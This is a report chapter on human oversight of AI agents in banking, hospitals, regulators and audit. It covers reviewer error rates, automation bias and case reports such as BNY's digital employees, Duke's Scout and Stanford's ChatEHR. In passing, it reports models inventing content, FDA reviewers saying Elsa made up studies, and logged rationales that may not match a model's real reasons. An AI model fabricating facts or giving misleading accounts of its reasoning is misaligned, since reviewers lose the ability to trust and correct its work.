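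### Remedies that nobody has properly tested

Huang and colleagues combine several safeguards in a protocol for accountants, who record an independent estimate, receive the AI's output with a source for each claim, check the evidence and document a conclusion. They have not tested whether the protocol improves accountants' judgments, but they did test a search method on 18 figures from three banks' annual reports, which ran to 1,406 pages. The method ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. The researchers stress that finding the page is different from confirming the figure in the table. A reviewer could easily overlook this difference when a link opens in the right place.

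A firm can plant known errors among an agent's outputs to measure what its reviewers catch. Researchers use this method too, but there appears to be no trial of whether planting errors regularly keeps professionals alert in their ordinary work. Planted errors need to resemble the agent's real ones, including omissions, or the measured catch rate will be too high. The firm should also count how many correct files in the same batch the reviewers overturn, and it must remove every planted error before the file goes any further.

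The case for sampling by risk also rests on reasoning rather than trials. Suppose the bank can pick out the 100 riskiest of the 1,000 files, and these contain 20 of the agent's 40 errors. The same reviewer would catch 12 of the 20 and wrongly overturn about two of the 80 correct files. The bank would end up with 30 errors, fewer than the 35 it had when the reviewer read everything, with a tenth of the reading. This result depends on how well the bank can predict where the errors are, so the bank also needs to check a random sample of the other 900 files.

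A second reader can help or harm, depending on who has the final say. The table assumes two reviewers who each have the original catch and overturn rates and whose mistakes are independent:

| Rule for changing the agent's answer | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 16 | 19 | 35 |
| Either of two reviewers can overturn | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| Both reviewers must agree to overturn | 26 | Fewer than 1 | 26 |

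Letting either reviewer overturn the agent catches the most errors but leaves the bank worse off than with no review. Requiring both to agree leaves the fewest errors, and the second reviewer only has to read the 43 or so files the first wants to change. In practice, reviewers' mistakes are not independent, and a second reviewer who sees the first's reasons may just defer to them. A bank that most fears one kind of error, such as clearing someone on a sanctions list, may still prefer to let either reviewer stop the file.

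A model can also be the second reader. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and together the systems found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which usually increase when several systems' findings are pooled.

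*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* offers a partial solution for omissions. The software has a model list the important facts from a consultation without seeing the clinical note, then look for each fact in the note, rather than asking it whether anything is missing. On real notes, this method flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 22% of those in which an extensive search had found nothing wrong. A compliance officer could similarly list what a complete file should contain before reading the agent's assessment, although the study tested only models.

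### Reviewing one answer and supervising a long run

In most of these experiments, a professional judged one recommendation about one case and had the facts at hand. An agent checking a client may open forty documents, run several searches and record dozens of facts before making a recommendation. The reviewer sees a conclusion based on facts the agent selected. If the agent misread the client's limits at the start, every later check can still pass, as happened with the investment portfolios in Bek and colleagues' test.

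If a bank has the reviewer approve every step of a 20-step task and the reviewer wrongly stops 2% of correct steps, about a third of faultless runs will be interrupted at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). Reviewers who face constant requests may also start to approve them without reading. Checking only at the end avoids both problems, but correcting an early mistake then means repeating everything that followed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected the AI less often when doing so took more effort. Similarly, a reviewer might let a doubtful ownership figure stand if changing it meant running the whole check again.

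Supervisors also need to recognise when an agent has a systematic fault by seeing a series of cases. The closest evidence comes from *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). Its first experiment included 105 doctors, recruited online, with an average of 13 years' experience. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients, one after another. An AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately found out whether the patient recovered.

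The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors still tended to trust the labels and struggled to learn from the results that the labels were wrong. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors also failed to notice this.

The doctors' own choices probably made the fault harder to see. Doctors who trusted the labels gave the drug to fewer of the "less sensitive" patients and so saw fewer of them recover. A bank can have the same problem if its officers read only the files that the agent refers to them, because they won't find out how many files were wrongly marked "clear".

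Reviewers probably tend to accept wrong answers in long runs as they do with single recommendations, since longer runs are harder to check and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as checking gets harder. The percentages do not apply to long runs, because the physician trials put errors in half the cases, while a good agent's errors may be so rare that a reviewer goes weeks without seeing one. A reviewer with access to the agent's log could also find evidence that a single answer would not contain, such as a search that returned nothing. No published trial appears to measure how well compliance officers or auditors supervise complete runs.

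### Loss of skill

To catch an agent's errors, reviewers need knowledge that they may stop using once the agent does the work. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Analysts who no longer check files themselves might become less able to spot mistakes. If their catch rate in the illustration fell from 60% to 40%, the bank would have 43 errors after review, more than the agent made.

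There is little direct evidence that using AI weakens professionals' judgment in audit or compliance. Seethamraju and Hecimovic used qualitative methods to study loss of skill and complacency in audit firms. The firms said that controlled use of AI tools and training for junior auditors had prepared them for these risks, but such accounts can't show whether anyone's judgment has declined. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on a related effect. They predict that auditors who delegate work to generative AI will have less intrinsic motivation and then show poorer judgment on a later task.

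New staff may be at greater risk than experienced ones, because they could start reviewing before they have learned to do the work themselves. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. A compliance department could have each analyst complete a few files a month without the agent and compare the results with the agent's. This would keep the analysts in practice and show both what the agent misses and whether the analysts are getting worse.

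## Case reports from banks and compliance departments

Most public information about how banks build and supervise agents comes from the banks themselves and from companies that sell to them. BNY, a large American bank that safeguards securities and moves payments for other financial institutions, says it teaches its staff to build agents on a shared platform. The investment bank Goldman Sachs says its engineers instead watched specialists at work and then built agents for them.

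### How BNY staff build agents

BNY's staff can use AI models from several companies through one platform, Eliza. According to OpenAI (2025), which supplies some of those models, Eliza applies the same permissions and security rules to all of them, and employees must complete training before using the platform.

Staff can also take a 40-hour course during paid working hours. Microsoft, which sells BNY cloud computing and its Copilot assistant, reports that about 2,300 employees have finished the course since April 2025. Each participant must build a working prototype that solves a real problem in their part of the bank.

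BNY has sixteen steps between an idea and a working agent, including review boards, compliance checks and evaluations of model risk. OpenAI describes three of the bodies involved. A data use review board includes specialists in areas such as privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property. A release board reconsiders each project before it goes into use, and a senior council evaluates new or high-impact cases.

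Neither company reports how many projects fail. If every graduate finished a prototype, the course has produced about 2,300 of them. Other banks could learn a lot from knowing how many passed all sixteen steps and why the rest did not.

### Personal agents and digital employees

In December 2025, 20,000 BNY employees were building agents, according to OpenAI. That was about two in five of the roughly 48,100 staff counted in InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Very few of these agents do the bank's core work, which BNY gives to what it calls *digital employees*. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* describes each as a bundle of agents with its own login and email address.

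| | Agents that staff build for themselves | Digital employees |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 20,000 people building them | Nearly 140 in the whole bank |
| Typical work | Summarising risk reports, preparing material for clients | Correcting payments, answering payment inquiries, repairing code |
| Who can use them | The builder or, for some teams and roles, up to ten colleagues | The department that runs them |
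| Who checks the output | Presumably the person who uses it | A human supervisor, who also assigns the tasks |

The limit on sharing personal agents probably does a lot to contain their mistakes. If an analyst's agent misreads a risk report, the analyst may notice, and at most ten colleagues have the same agent. A faulty digital employee, by contrast, could repeat its mistake on thousands of payments.

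The supervisor of a digital employee can't check everything personally. *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026) reports that Rachel Lewis, then BNY's head of payment operations, oversaw nine digital employees and thousands of people. Other staff presumably did most of the daily review.

Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that BNY logs every action a digital employee takes and the rationale for it. A reviewer can use the log to see which records the agent opened. The rationale is less reliable evidence, because a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

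### The payment-address agent

BNY's payments team used to correct thousands of faulty payments a day by hand, many of them with missing country codes or garbled addresses. It first tried robotic process automation, in which software follows a fixed script through each screen. The scripts repeatedly had problems with the bank's mix of old and new systems. Lewis told Microsoft that maintaining them took so much effort that people "were effectively doing two jobs instead of one." The trouble with these scripts is one of the few failures in BNY's published accounts.

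Lewis's team then worked with the bank's engineers to build an agent with a single narrow task:

1. The agent reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment.
2. It queries a mapping service to work out which place the address means. "York", for example, could be in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia.
3. It checks the country code.
4. It submits the corrected payment to a person for review.

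The narrow scope makes the agent easier to test. The payments team could collect old addresses, including several from places called York, and record the right country for each. A reviewer can also see the whole proposed change at a glance, which is impossible with a forty-document client file.

Lewis reports that checks which once took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds. If the agent saved five minutes on each of 2,000 payments a day, the bank would save about 167 hours a day, the work of about 20 people. But it is unclear whether the 30 seconds include the human review. If they do, the reviewer has time to compare an address with a map, but probably not to find out that the client meant a different York.

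The number of open payment investigations also fell by nearly 80%. Faster investigations alone could have caused this, even if just as many payments went wrong. The number open at any time is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. If 100 arrive each day, cutting the average time from five days to one reduces the number open from 500 to 100, a fall of 80%.

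Another BNY agent reads clients' emails about late payments, collects the relevant records and drafts a reply for a manager to review. Clients who once waited days now get an answer the same day. Microsoft gives no error rate for either agent.

### Correct answers that reviewers sent back

Supervisors at BNY watch a dashboard that shows how many transactions a digital employee has processed, how long they took, which ones it missed and whether reviewers approved its work. The payments team noticed that reviewers, who were used to the way people had done the work, were returning some responses that were not wrong.

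Microsoft reports that the team responded as it would with a new employee, through "coaching, recalibration, retraining." It is unclear from this whether the team retrained the reviewers or changed the agent. If an agent puts the postcode on a different line but the payment system accepts either format, the bank should probably explain this to the reviewers. Changing the agent would preserve an unnecessary habit and might introduce a real fault.

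The episode also shows why a bank can't treat its return rate as an error rate. Suppose reviewers send back 50 of 1,000 responses, but 30 of those 50 were correct. The dashboard would show a 5% return rate, although reviewers had found errors in only 2% of the responses. The true error rate could be higher than 2%, because reviewers may have missed errors in the responses they approved. To estimate the true rate, someone would have to re-examine the returned responses and a random sample of the approved ones.

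### How Goldman's engineers learned the work

Goldman chose to use agents for client onboarding, which includes KYC checks, and for trade accounting, in which staff compare the bank's record of each trade with the other party's confirmation and with bank statements. Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, told American Banker that ordinary rule-based software can do most of this work, and that the bank needs people for the exceptions. At 100 million transactions a day, an exception rate of just 1% would leave people with a million to handle daily.

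Engineers from Goldman and Anthropic observed how specialists used their computers, how they actually did their work and where it slowed down. By February 2026 Anthropic's engineers had spent six months working inside the bank, according to a CNBC report that the news site OODA Loop summarised. Eliciting requirements by observation can reveal habits that specialists would not think to mention.

BNY is exploring a faster way to write instructions for a new digital employee. An employee would record a workflow, and Eliza would map it and draft the instructions. Microsoft reports that this takes about an hour instead of weeks. A recording shows what an analyst did but not always why. If the analyst pauses over a client's name and then moves on, an engineer in the room can ask about the pause.

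Goldman's agents read documents, pick out the people and companies in them, and make what Argenti calls "micro decisions". For example, an agent may decide whether to ask a client for another document. Or it may find that a client and the client's spouse both own part of a company, in which case the spouse needs a separate KYC check.

Argenti describes these decisions as "not rules, but based on reasoning", but the spouse example is partly a rule. Once the model has worked out from the documents that the co-owner is the client's spouse, software could enforce "check any spouse who is a co-owner" by opening the second check automatically. Deciding whether a document is good enough is harder to reduce to a rule, and Argenti doesn't say who set the limits within which the agent decides.

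Goldman can probably also measure the accounting agent's errors much more easily than the onboarding agent's. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker that software can compare a settlement amount extracted by Claude with the entry in the ledger. But no ledger records whether a client's explanation was adequate.

### Five to ten times the cases

According to Argenti, the same people could handle five to ten times as many cases with the agents. Suppose an onboarding analyst now completes ten files in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 minutes. At five times that pace, the analyst would have just under ten minutes per file, and at ten times, just under five. That may be enough for a simple client, but for a complicated one the analyst would have to rely on the agent's selection of facts, which carries the risk of omissions found in the experiments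 on review.

Another Goldman executive, Chris Churchman, runs Marquee, the bank's digital platform for institutional clients. *高盛的“AI实战”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports his view that an answer may be useless even if 90% of its facts are right. The reader doesn't know which 10% is wrong and so has to check everything, which can cancel out the time saved.

Marquee AI, a Goldman research assistant then available only to the bank's own staff, ties every important statement to a source document or a repeatable calculation, which should make checking faster. Churchman also worries that automation will interrupt how junior staff learn from senior ones, since much of a bank's knowledge has never been written down. The engineers who build the bank's next agents would then have fewer experts to observe.

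### What has happened at Goldman since

In February 2026 Argenti described the onboarding and accounting agents as early-stage and expected to launch them "soon". By November Goldman's engineering teams were running them in the back office, according to State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026). Goldman does not appear to have published a launch date, the number of cases handled or an error rate, so outsiders cannot check whether capacity increased as promised.

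Argenti did report some results at a conference in Turin in October (Constantin, 2026, *Goldman's Marco Argenti*). He said that teams were finishing three-month projects in two months, and that the bank assumes its models will make mistakes and designs its systems around that. The goal, though, is for large processes to run from end to end with no human step, which is much looser supervision than the human review that American Banker described in February. Banking Exchange lists client onboarding, regulatory reporting and enterprise risk management among six areas that Goldman plans to redesign.

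Goldman also has a financial interest in Anthropic's reputation, since it was a lead underwriter of Anthropic's share offering in November. This is a reason to want figures from someone else, but not to dismiss Argenti's description of how the engineers worked.

### Why Goldman's traders lost their coding tools

For a while, Goldman let traders and bankers build software themselves. In July 2026 Argenti praised tools they had built with AI and then handed to engineers to improve. In October the bank restricted Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub coding tools to engineers and "strats", who combine trading, quantitative research and programming. State of AI, citing Bloomberg, reports that the change followed a review of productivity and risk. Traders had been using the tools to monitor clients' trading and model market positions.

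In *Goldman Sachs*, Cornelißen (2026) calls the bank's explanation thin and thinks the underlying problem is more likely rules and training. Cornelißen adds that the affected teams have no internal replacement for now and are working more slowly again. Goldman has not published evidence that a trader's tool caused a loss or that the tools worked badly.

PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) contrasts Goldman's restriction with BNY's approach, but the two banks were letting staff do different things. A coding agent can write and run programs, usually with the same access to files as the person using it. BNY's staff build their agents inside Eliza, which controls what the agents can access and who can share them. Goldman's traders can still use the bank's own AI assistant, so the restriction is weak evidence about whether they can write good instructions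 for an agent.

In their core operations, both banks had engineers build agents with specialists who knew the work. Payments specialists helped build BNY's address agent, and specialists also helped design Goldman's onboarding agent. The clearest difference is that BNY lets thousands of other employees build small agents for themselves.

Goldman's use of Claude also depends on Anthropic's terms. In April 2026 the bank's staff in Hong Kong lost access to Claude, according to Reuters' *Goldman cuts access to Anthropic's Claude for Hong Kong bankers, source says*. State of AI adds that Goldman had interpreted its contract with Anthropic strictly, and that ChatGPT and Gemini remained available. No report suggests this affected the onboarding agents. A bank that wants to switch models quickly should keep its instructions and test cases separate from any one supplier's product.

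### Savings without error rates

Published figures on compliance and legal work tend to cover time and volume. OpenAI reports that BNY's contract assistant cuts the legal review of a supplier contract from four hours to one. BNY reviews more than 3,000 such contracts a year, so the assistant would save about 9,000 hours a year, roughly the work of five full-time lawyers. OpenAI does not report how many important clauses the assistant misses, or how many the lawyers missed in the four-hour reviews.

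Company-wide results are even harder to interpret. Forrester, which worked with BNY for months and sells advice on AI strategy, presents the bank's 21% growth in pre-tax income as a sign that BNY's approach is working. But many other things affect a bank's profits, and PYMNTS's *BNY Says 96% of Employees Use In-House AI Platform* reports that BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, was still calling AI "an expense story" in July 2025. A better test would be to give an agent to half of the payments teams first and compare their speed and errors with those of the other half before the rest get it.

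No bank appears to have published error rates for a language-model agent that investigates money-laundering alerts. In this work, software flags unusual transactions, and analysts decide which to close and which to investigate further. A bank could easily publish figures that sound reassuring and still hide a serious problem. Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 alerts, of which 200 are genuinely suspicious:

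| | Suspicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closes the alert | 30 | 5,970 | 6,000 |
| Agent refers it to an analyst | 170 | 3,830 | 4,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The bank could truthfully report that the agent had cut analysts' caseload by 60% and that 99.5% of its closures were correct. But the agent would have missed 30 of the 200 suspicious cases, or 15%. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many the analysts used to miss.

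A small audit might not reveal the problem. If the bank checked a random 200 of the closed alerts, it would have about a 37% chance of finding no mistakes (0.995²⁰⁰). A better test would be to give the agent some old cases that investigators had already confirmed as suspicious and count how many it closed.

Failed projects are probably much more common than the published accounts suggest. Companies have little reason to publicise agents they abandoned, and suppliers have even less. Axios reports that Vince has cited an MIT study in which 95% of companies building AI got no return on their investment, and has argued that BNY was an exception. A bank planning its own programme can use BNY's account to learn who should take part and which checks to include, but not to estimate its chances of success.

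### Regulators' own agents

Financial regulators have begun to consider agents for their own work. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is exploring them as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June 2026 that the aim was to tackle market abuse faster, with supervisors using the data alongside their own judgment. The FCA also plans to use generative AI to speed up authorisations and sort the information firms send it.

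The FCA regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is due to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more, including law and accountancy firms. PYMNTS expects it to need software that reads filings and ranks firms by risk, so that investigators can start with the riskiest.

These are mostly plans, and the FCA does not appear to have published results from an agent of its own. If it ranks firms this way, it will also need to inspect a few low-ranked firms at random, just as a bank has to sample the files its agent marks "clear".

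## Case reports from hospitals and audit firms

Banks have published time savings for their agents but hardly any error rates. Two American academic hospitals have reported who writes the instructions, what went wrong in testing and how often one of their systems makes mistakes. Large audit firms have published much less.

### Reusable tasks at Duke

At Duke University Health System in North Carolina, clinicians can type an instruction about a patient, such as "summarize this admission", and an agent called Scout carries it out. Scout searches the patient's notes, test results and medications in several steps, then answers with a citation for every claim. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), by Yeh, Gao and colleagues at the institute that built Scout, covers the agent's first eleven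 months.

A user can save an instruction as a *SmartTask* and reuse it on another patient by typing a full stop and a short name. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 people ran 80,465 tasks, and 15,322 of these used one of 752 SmartTasks. Clinicians wrote many of the SmartTasks alone and others with the institute's staff, but the usage records don't distinguish the two.

The evidence that Duke requires for a SmartTask increases with the number of people who use it:

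| Stage | Users | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval, but the user checks every output |
| Trial | About 1–5 | More than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patients |
| Limited launch | About 6–20 | At least 30 runs, also assessed for safety, with teaching material and central review |
| Duke Approved | Everyone eligible | Continuing automatic fact-checks, consistency checks and grading by a model |

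Only two SmartTasks had reached the last stage by August 2026. The trial stage can easily miss a fault. One that spoils one output in ten has a 41% chance of appearing at least once across five patients (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 96% across 30 runs. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

People also reused instructions without saving them. In 21,346 tasks, more than the SmartTasks account for, someone applied exactly the same unsaved text to at least two patients. Scout logs these tasks, but colleagues could spread an instruction through a whole department by email without it going through the stages in the table. Yeh and colleagues still recommend letting anyone write tasks, because restrictions at Duke had pushed clinicians to develop them in personal documents that nobody oversaw.

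In an earlier randomised trial across seven specialties, Scout cut the time to complete a task by 37.6%, and its answers met preset standards for being no less accurate, complete or relevant. The researchers checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found no invented content, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6% (roughly 3/187).

### Two faults and two kinds of repair

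In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a task that drafts hospital discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up incorrectly. For example, if a note says "one tablet in the morning and two at night, then one at night after a week", a summary that gives the dose as three tablets a day is right only for the first week. The outputs looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error.

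The team changed the task so that it copies medication details word for word and never calculates a dose. It later added the same rule to Scout's general instructions so that it applied to every user. No wrong dose from the task reached a patient's record.

The new rule is still a written instruction that the software does not enforce. In May the institute found a fault that needed a change to the software. The part of Scout that gathers evidence could fail midway, and Scout might then write an unsupported answer. The institute moved the check for evidence to just before Scout writes its answer, and added two automatic tests that run before every release. The software enforces this check, and a clinician without programming skills could not have built it.

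Clinicians at Duke also rely on central staff for security, training, logs and cost control. A typical task that searched a patient's whole history cost $1.51 in model fees, compared with $0.13 for one that searched the last 30 days. The institute removed the whole-history shortcut, though users can still enter the dates themselves.

### Experts and data scientists at Stanford

Stanford Medicine's system, ChatEHR, gives a model the patient's full record. Clinicians can question the model in a chat window, and the hospital can run *automations*, which apply fixed prompts and scripts to many patients. Automations are less autonomous than Scout, but someone still has to specify what they look for.

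*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two pilots from 2024 that shaped how Stanford builds LLM tools. The first summarised patients' histories before visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable. The second drafted summaries of nurses' shifts, using a prompt that defined the contents of an ideal note for a patient with acute chest pain. Six nurses assessed these summaries, and only one in eight was usable. Shah and colleagues concluded that people who know the work must refine the prompts in close contact with the clinic or ward that will use them.

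Stanford's data scientists and engineers now connect the data and run the automations, while experts help create a test set of real records with approved answers. The team reruns the test set whenever a model changes. It also adds clinicians' later corrections to the set.

Seven automations are in routine use. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, the team's own web page, gives the time savings in this table, and Shah and colleagues give the other figures:

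| Automation | Time or workload | What clinicians did with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Find patients suitable for inpatient hospice care | Screens 600 charts to find 10–40 patients, avoiding 18–20 hours' work a day | 81% of feedback agreed; 20% of confirmed patients were referred |
| Find surgical patients who need a hospital physician too | No figure | 77.9% of feedback agreed; the service saw half the confirmed patients |
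| Detect infections after surgery | 40% less chart review | Target is for reviewers to confirm 10% of flags |
| Sort referrals at the contact centre | 17.7% less time; backlog down from five days to two | No figure |

The agreement rates cover only patients whom the automation flagged. Suppose 40 of the 600 patients are suitable for hospice care, and the automation flags 30 patients, 24 of them correctly. Clinicians would agree with 80% of the flags, even though the automation missed 16 suitable patients. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged charts would reveal such misses. The same check would work for files that a bank's agent clears.

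Stanford gave the infection screen the opposite bias, setting it to catch as many infections as possible, so reviewers expect to reject about nine flags in ten. They are unlikely to accept a flag just because a machine raised it, but they could get into the habit of rejecting flags too quickly.

### Errors in Stanford's summaries

Shah and colleagues also measured errors in summaries written in the chat window. They took 719 summaries that clinicians had requested between September and December 2025, split each into separate claims and checked the claims against the patient's record. The average summary contained 0.73 *hallucinations*, claims with no basis in the record, and 1.60 *inaccuracies*, claims that contradict it. Half the summaries had no more than one such claim. In a manual review during the pilot, most errors involved the order of events, numbers, or who had done what.

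Users' ratings would have revealed little of this, because only about 5% of users left any feedback and two-thirds of it was positive. The result does not show that ChatEHR is less accurate than Scout, because Duke's hand check counted only invented content and covered a trial rather than ordinary use.

By July 2026 more than 3,400 people were using ChatEHR, according to Shah Lab. Stanford estimated the benefit earlier, when about 100 people a day each asked it three questions. The estimate assumes that each question saves ten minutes, which adds up to 50 hours a day, worth $6,000 at $120 an hour, or about $2.2 million a year. If each question saves only five minutes, the benefit halves. Shah and colleagues point out that the time saved often comes in fragments too short for other work.

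Giving staff a secure chatbot is a much smaller step. Stanford did so in January 2024 with SecureGPT, but staff had to copy and paste from patients' records, which limited its use for long histories. *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* analyses 25,173 interactions by 3,913 users of a secure chatbot at an academic medical centre, an average of 6.4 each over about six months. Only 64.1% of the interactions concerned healthcare, and the most common task was writing professional messages. Stanford now holds "prompt-a-thons", in which staff write and test prompts together, and keeps a shared library of prompts.

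### Reviewers' agents at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new medicines and many medical devices can go on sale. In December 2025 it gave its staff tools to build agents for work such as reviewing applications and planning inspections. It also launched a two-month challenge for staff to build agents and demonstrate them in January. More than 70% of staff had already used the FDA's chatbot, Elsa. Hogan Lovells' *FDA says agentic AI is used for premarket reviews* adds that use was highest in the centres for medical devices and for biological products such as vaccines.

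A spokesperson called the agents "exploratory" and said they make no regulatory decisions, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*. In May 2026 the FDA added custom agents to Elsa itself. It also began connecting Elsa to a new platform that combines applications and other data from more than 40 sources, so that staff no longer have to upload every document. The FDA says its experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output.

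The agency does not appear to have published how many agents its reviewers built, how anyone tested them or how often they are wrong. Athni (2026) reports in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that some reviewers said the first version of Elsa made up studies or misrepresented research. Athni adds that the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some, and warns that sudden cuts could leave too few people to check the output.

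The FDA commissioner and the agency's chief AI officer had both left by July 2026, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quotes an industry specialist who found it unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

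### A physician's workflow for training scenarios

Small projects show in more detail how people build agents. At a simulation centre in Novara, Italy, health workers practise on staged emergencies. By an often-quoted estimate, a scenario of 10 to 20 minutes can take 24 hours to prepare. In *From prompt to platform*, Barra, Rodella and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to shorten the preparation time.

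They began with a customised version of ChatGPT. It asked the educator about the case, the learners and the learning objectives, then drafted one section at a time for the educator to correct. But it could consult only 12 documents and produce only text, and someone had to export and format the result.

Barra, a critical care physician with basic coding knowledge, then built an automated version in n8n, a program for connecting AI models and other software into a workflow:

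1. The educator describes the diagnosis, the learners, the patient and the actions that learners should take.
2. An agent searches textbooks and medical databases, and the educator confirms what it found.
3. Other agents write the objectives, the roles and equipment, the patient's history, the changes in the patient's condition and the points for discussion afterwards.
4. More agents produce matching blood tests and imaging reports.
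5. A reviewing agent compares the scenario with the request and with published standards for simulation.
6. An editing agent formats the document, and the system emails it to the educator for a final check.

The changes in the patient's condition require the most clinical judgment. In a scenario about a severe allergic reaction, for example, the patient's blood pressure should recover if the learners give adrenaline and keep falling if they delay. The educators found that building the workflow made them spell out knowledge they had left implicit.

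In 50 test runs, the workflow averaged 4.5 minutes. By Barra and colleagues' preliminary estimate, it saves 70–80% of the preparation time. If a scenario used to take 24 hours, an educator would still spend about five to seven, presumably mostly on checking and revising. The paper does not compare the quality of these scenarios with that of scenarios educators wrote themselves.

The project needed someone who could host n8n, set up access to several companies' models and deal with failures, but not an AI specialist or software engineer. Barra and colleagues recommend having technical support available. A compliance officer who has never written code would probably need help with all three tasks, though not with deciding what a good client assessment contains.

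### Synthetic physiotherapy notes

Privacy rules often prevent researchers from using patients' real notes. *Privacy-, linguistic-, and information-preserving synthesis of clinical documentation through generative agents* (van Velzen, van der Willigen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that a Dutch team built to write artificial notes instead. The team started with the records of 13 patients treated for low back pain at one physiotherapy clinic, all of whom had consented to this use. It deleted identifying details by hand and replaced the names of doctors and physiotherapists with invented ones. Agents with different roles then wrote new notes, using the real ones as examples of structure and language.

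The team assembled the agents in Flowise, where a user drags components into place and writes instructions in ordinary language. Only this part of the project was no-code. The team describes an eight-layer infrastructure, from data storage up to the finished product, with data engineers working mainly on the lower layers and data scientists on the upper ones. A physiotherapist could rewrite an agent's instructions in Flowise but would depend on these specialists to store the records securely and keep the models running.

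Software compared the artificial notes with the real ones for vocabulary, variety and meaning, and tested whether a program could tell them apart. A note could do well on all these measures and still prescribe an exercise that no physiotherapist would give that patient. Only someone who knows the treatment could catch this error, so clinical review matters even when the text looks authentic.

### Who writes and who checks in audit

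The hospitals let clinicians write instructions or help refine them. Audit firms and their suppliers have published little, and most of it describes auditors as reviewers. At PwC in Singapore, for example, the technology unit designs the prompts and guardrails, and specialists approve the drafts.

Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, describes a similar role for auditors in *How agent assisted steps stay under auditor control* (2026). When a client uploads a document, an agent identifies it and extracts the figures. An auditor must accept the figures before they go any further, a pause the company calls an approval gate. The agent also links each figure to its place in the document and keeps every discrepancy in a log until someone resolves it. The software also records when an auditor rejects a link between a document and an audit file.

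The company gives no results from audit firms, and it does not explain whether auditors' corrections also lead to better instructions for the agent.

KPMG expects agents to take over much of the routine work. Thomas Mackenzie, its audit chief technology officer, has said that "next to no human beings" will perform routine audit testing at the firm within two to three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (2026), an opinion piece by the consultant James O'Dowd. Such testing includes *vouching*, which means checking a recorded sale against the documents that prove it. An agent could do this for every sale instead of a sample. Someone still has to decide whether an invoice dated 2 January but recorded in December is a mistake or a sign that the company is inflating its annual sales.

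O'Dowd is worried because auditors learn to make such decisions by seeing hundreds of small errors early in their careers. Mackenzie has said that he will no longer hire graduates to prepare audit files. KPMG would then need another way to train the people who supervise its agents. That training matters because almost a quarter of the 523 recent recruits in KPMG's own study made an agent's report worse.

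### Accounting software at 79 firms

The best figures on accounting come from Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who studied ready-made AI bookkeeping software, not audits or agents that accountants specified themselves. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, they worked with a software company to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. They also surveyed 277 accountants, about a tenth of whom used AI every day.

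Accountants who used the software supported more clients each week and finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. They moved about 8.5% of their time, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Their ledgers were also 12% more detailed, which the researchers treat as a sign of better reporting. But more detail does not guarantee accuracy, because software can put an expense in a very specific but wrong category. Well-organised firms may also have adopted the software sooner, which would explain some of the difference.

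The software gives a confidence score with each suggestion. Experienced accountants gained more from using the software, and Choi and Xie think this may be because they are more willing to step in when the score is low. But accountants still tended to follow the software's suggestions for uncertain transactions, even though 62% of those surveyed worried about errors.

### A consulting report with invented references

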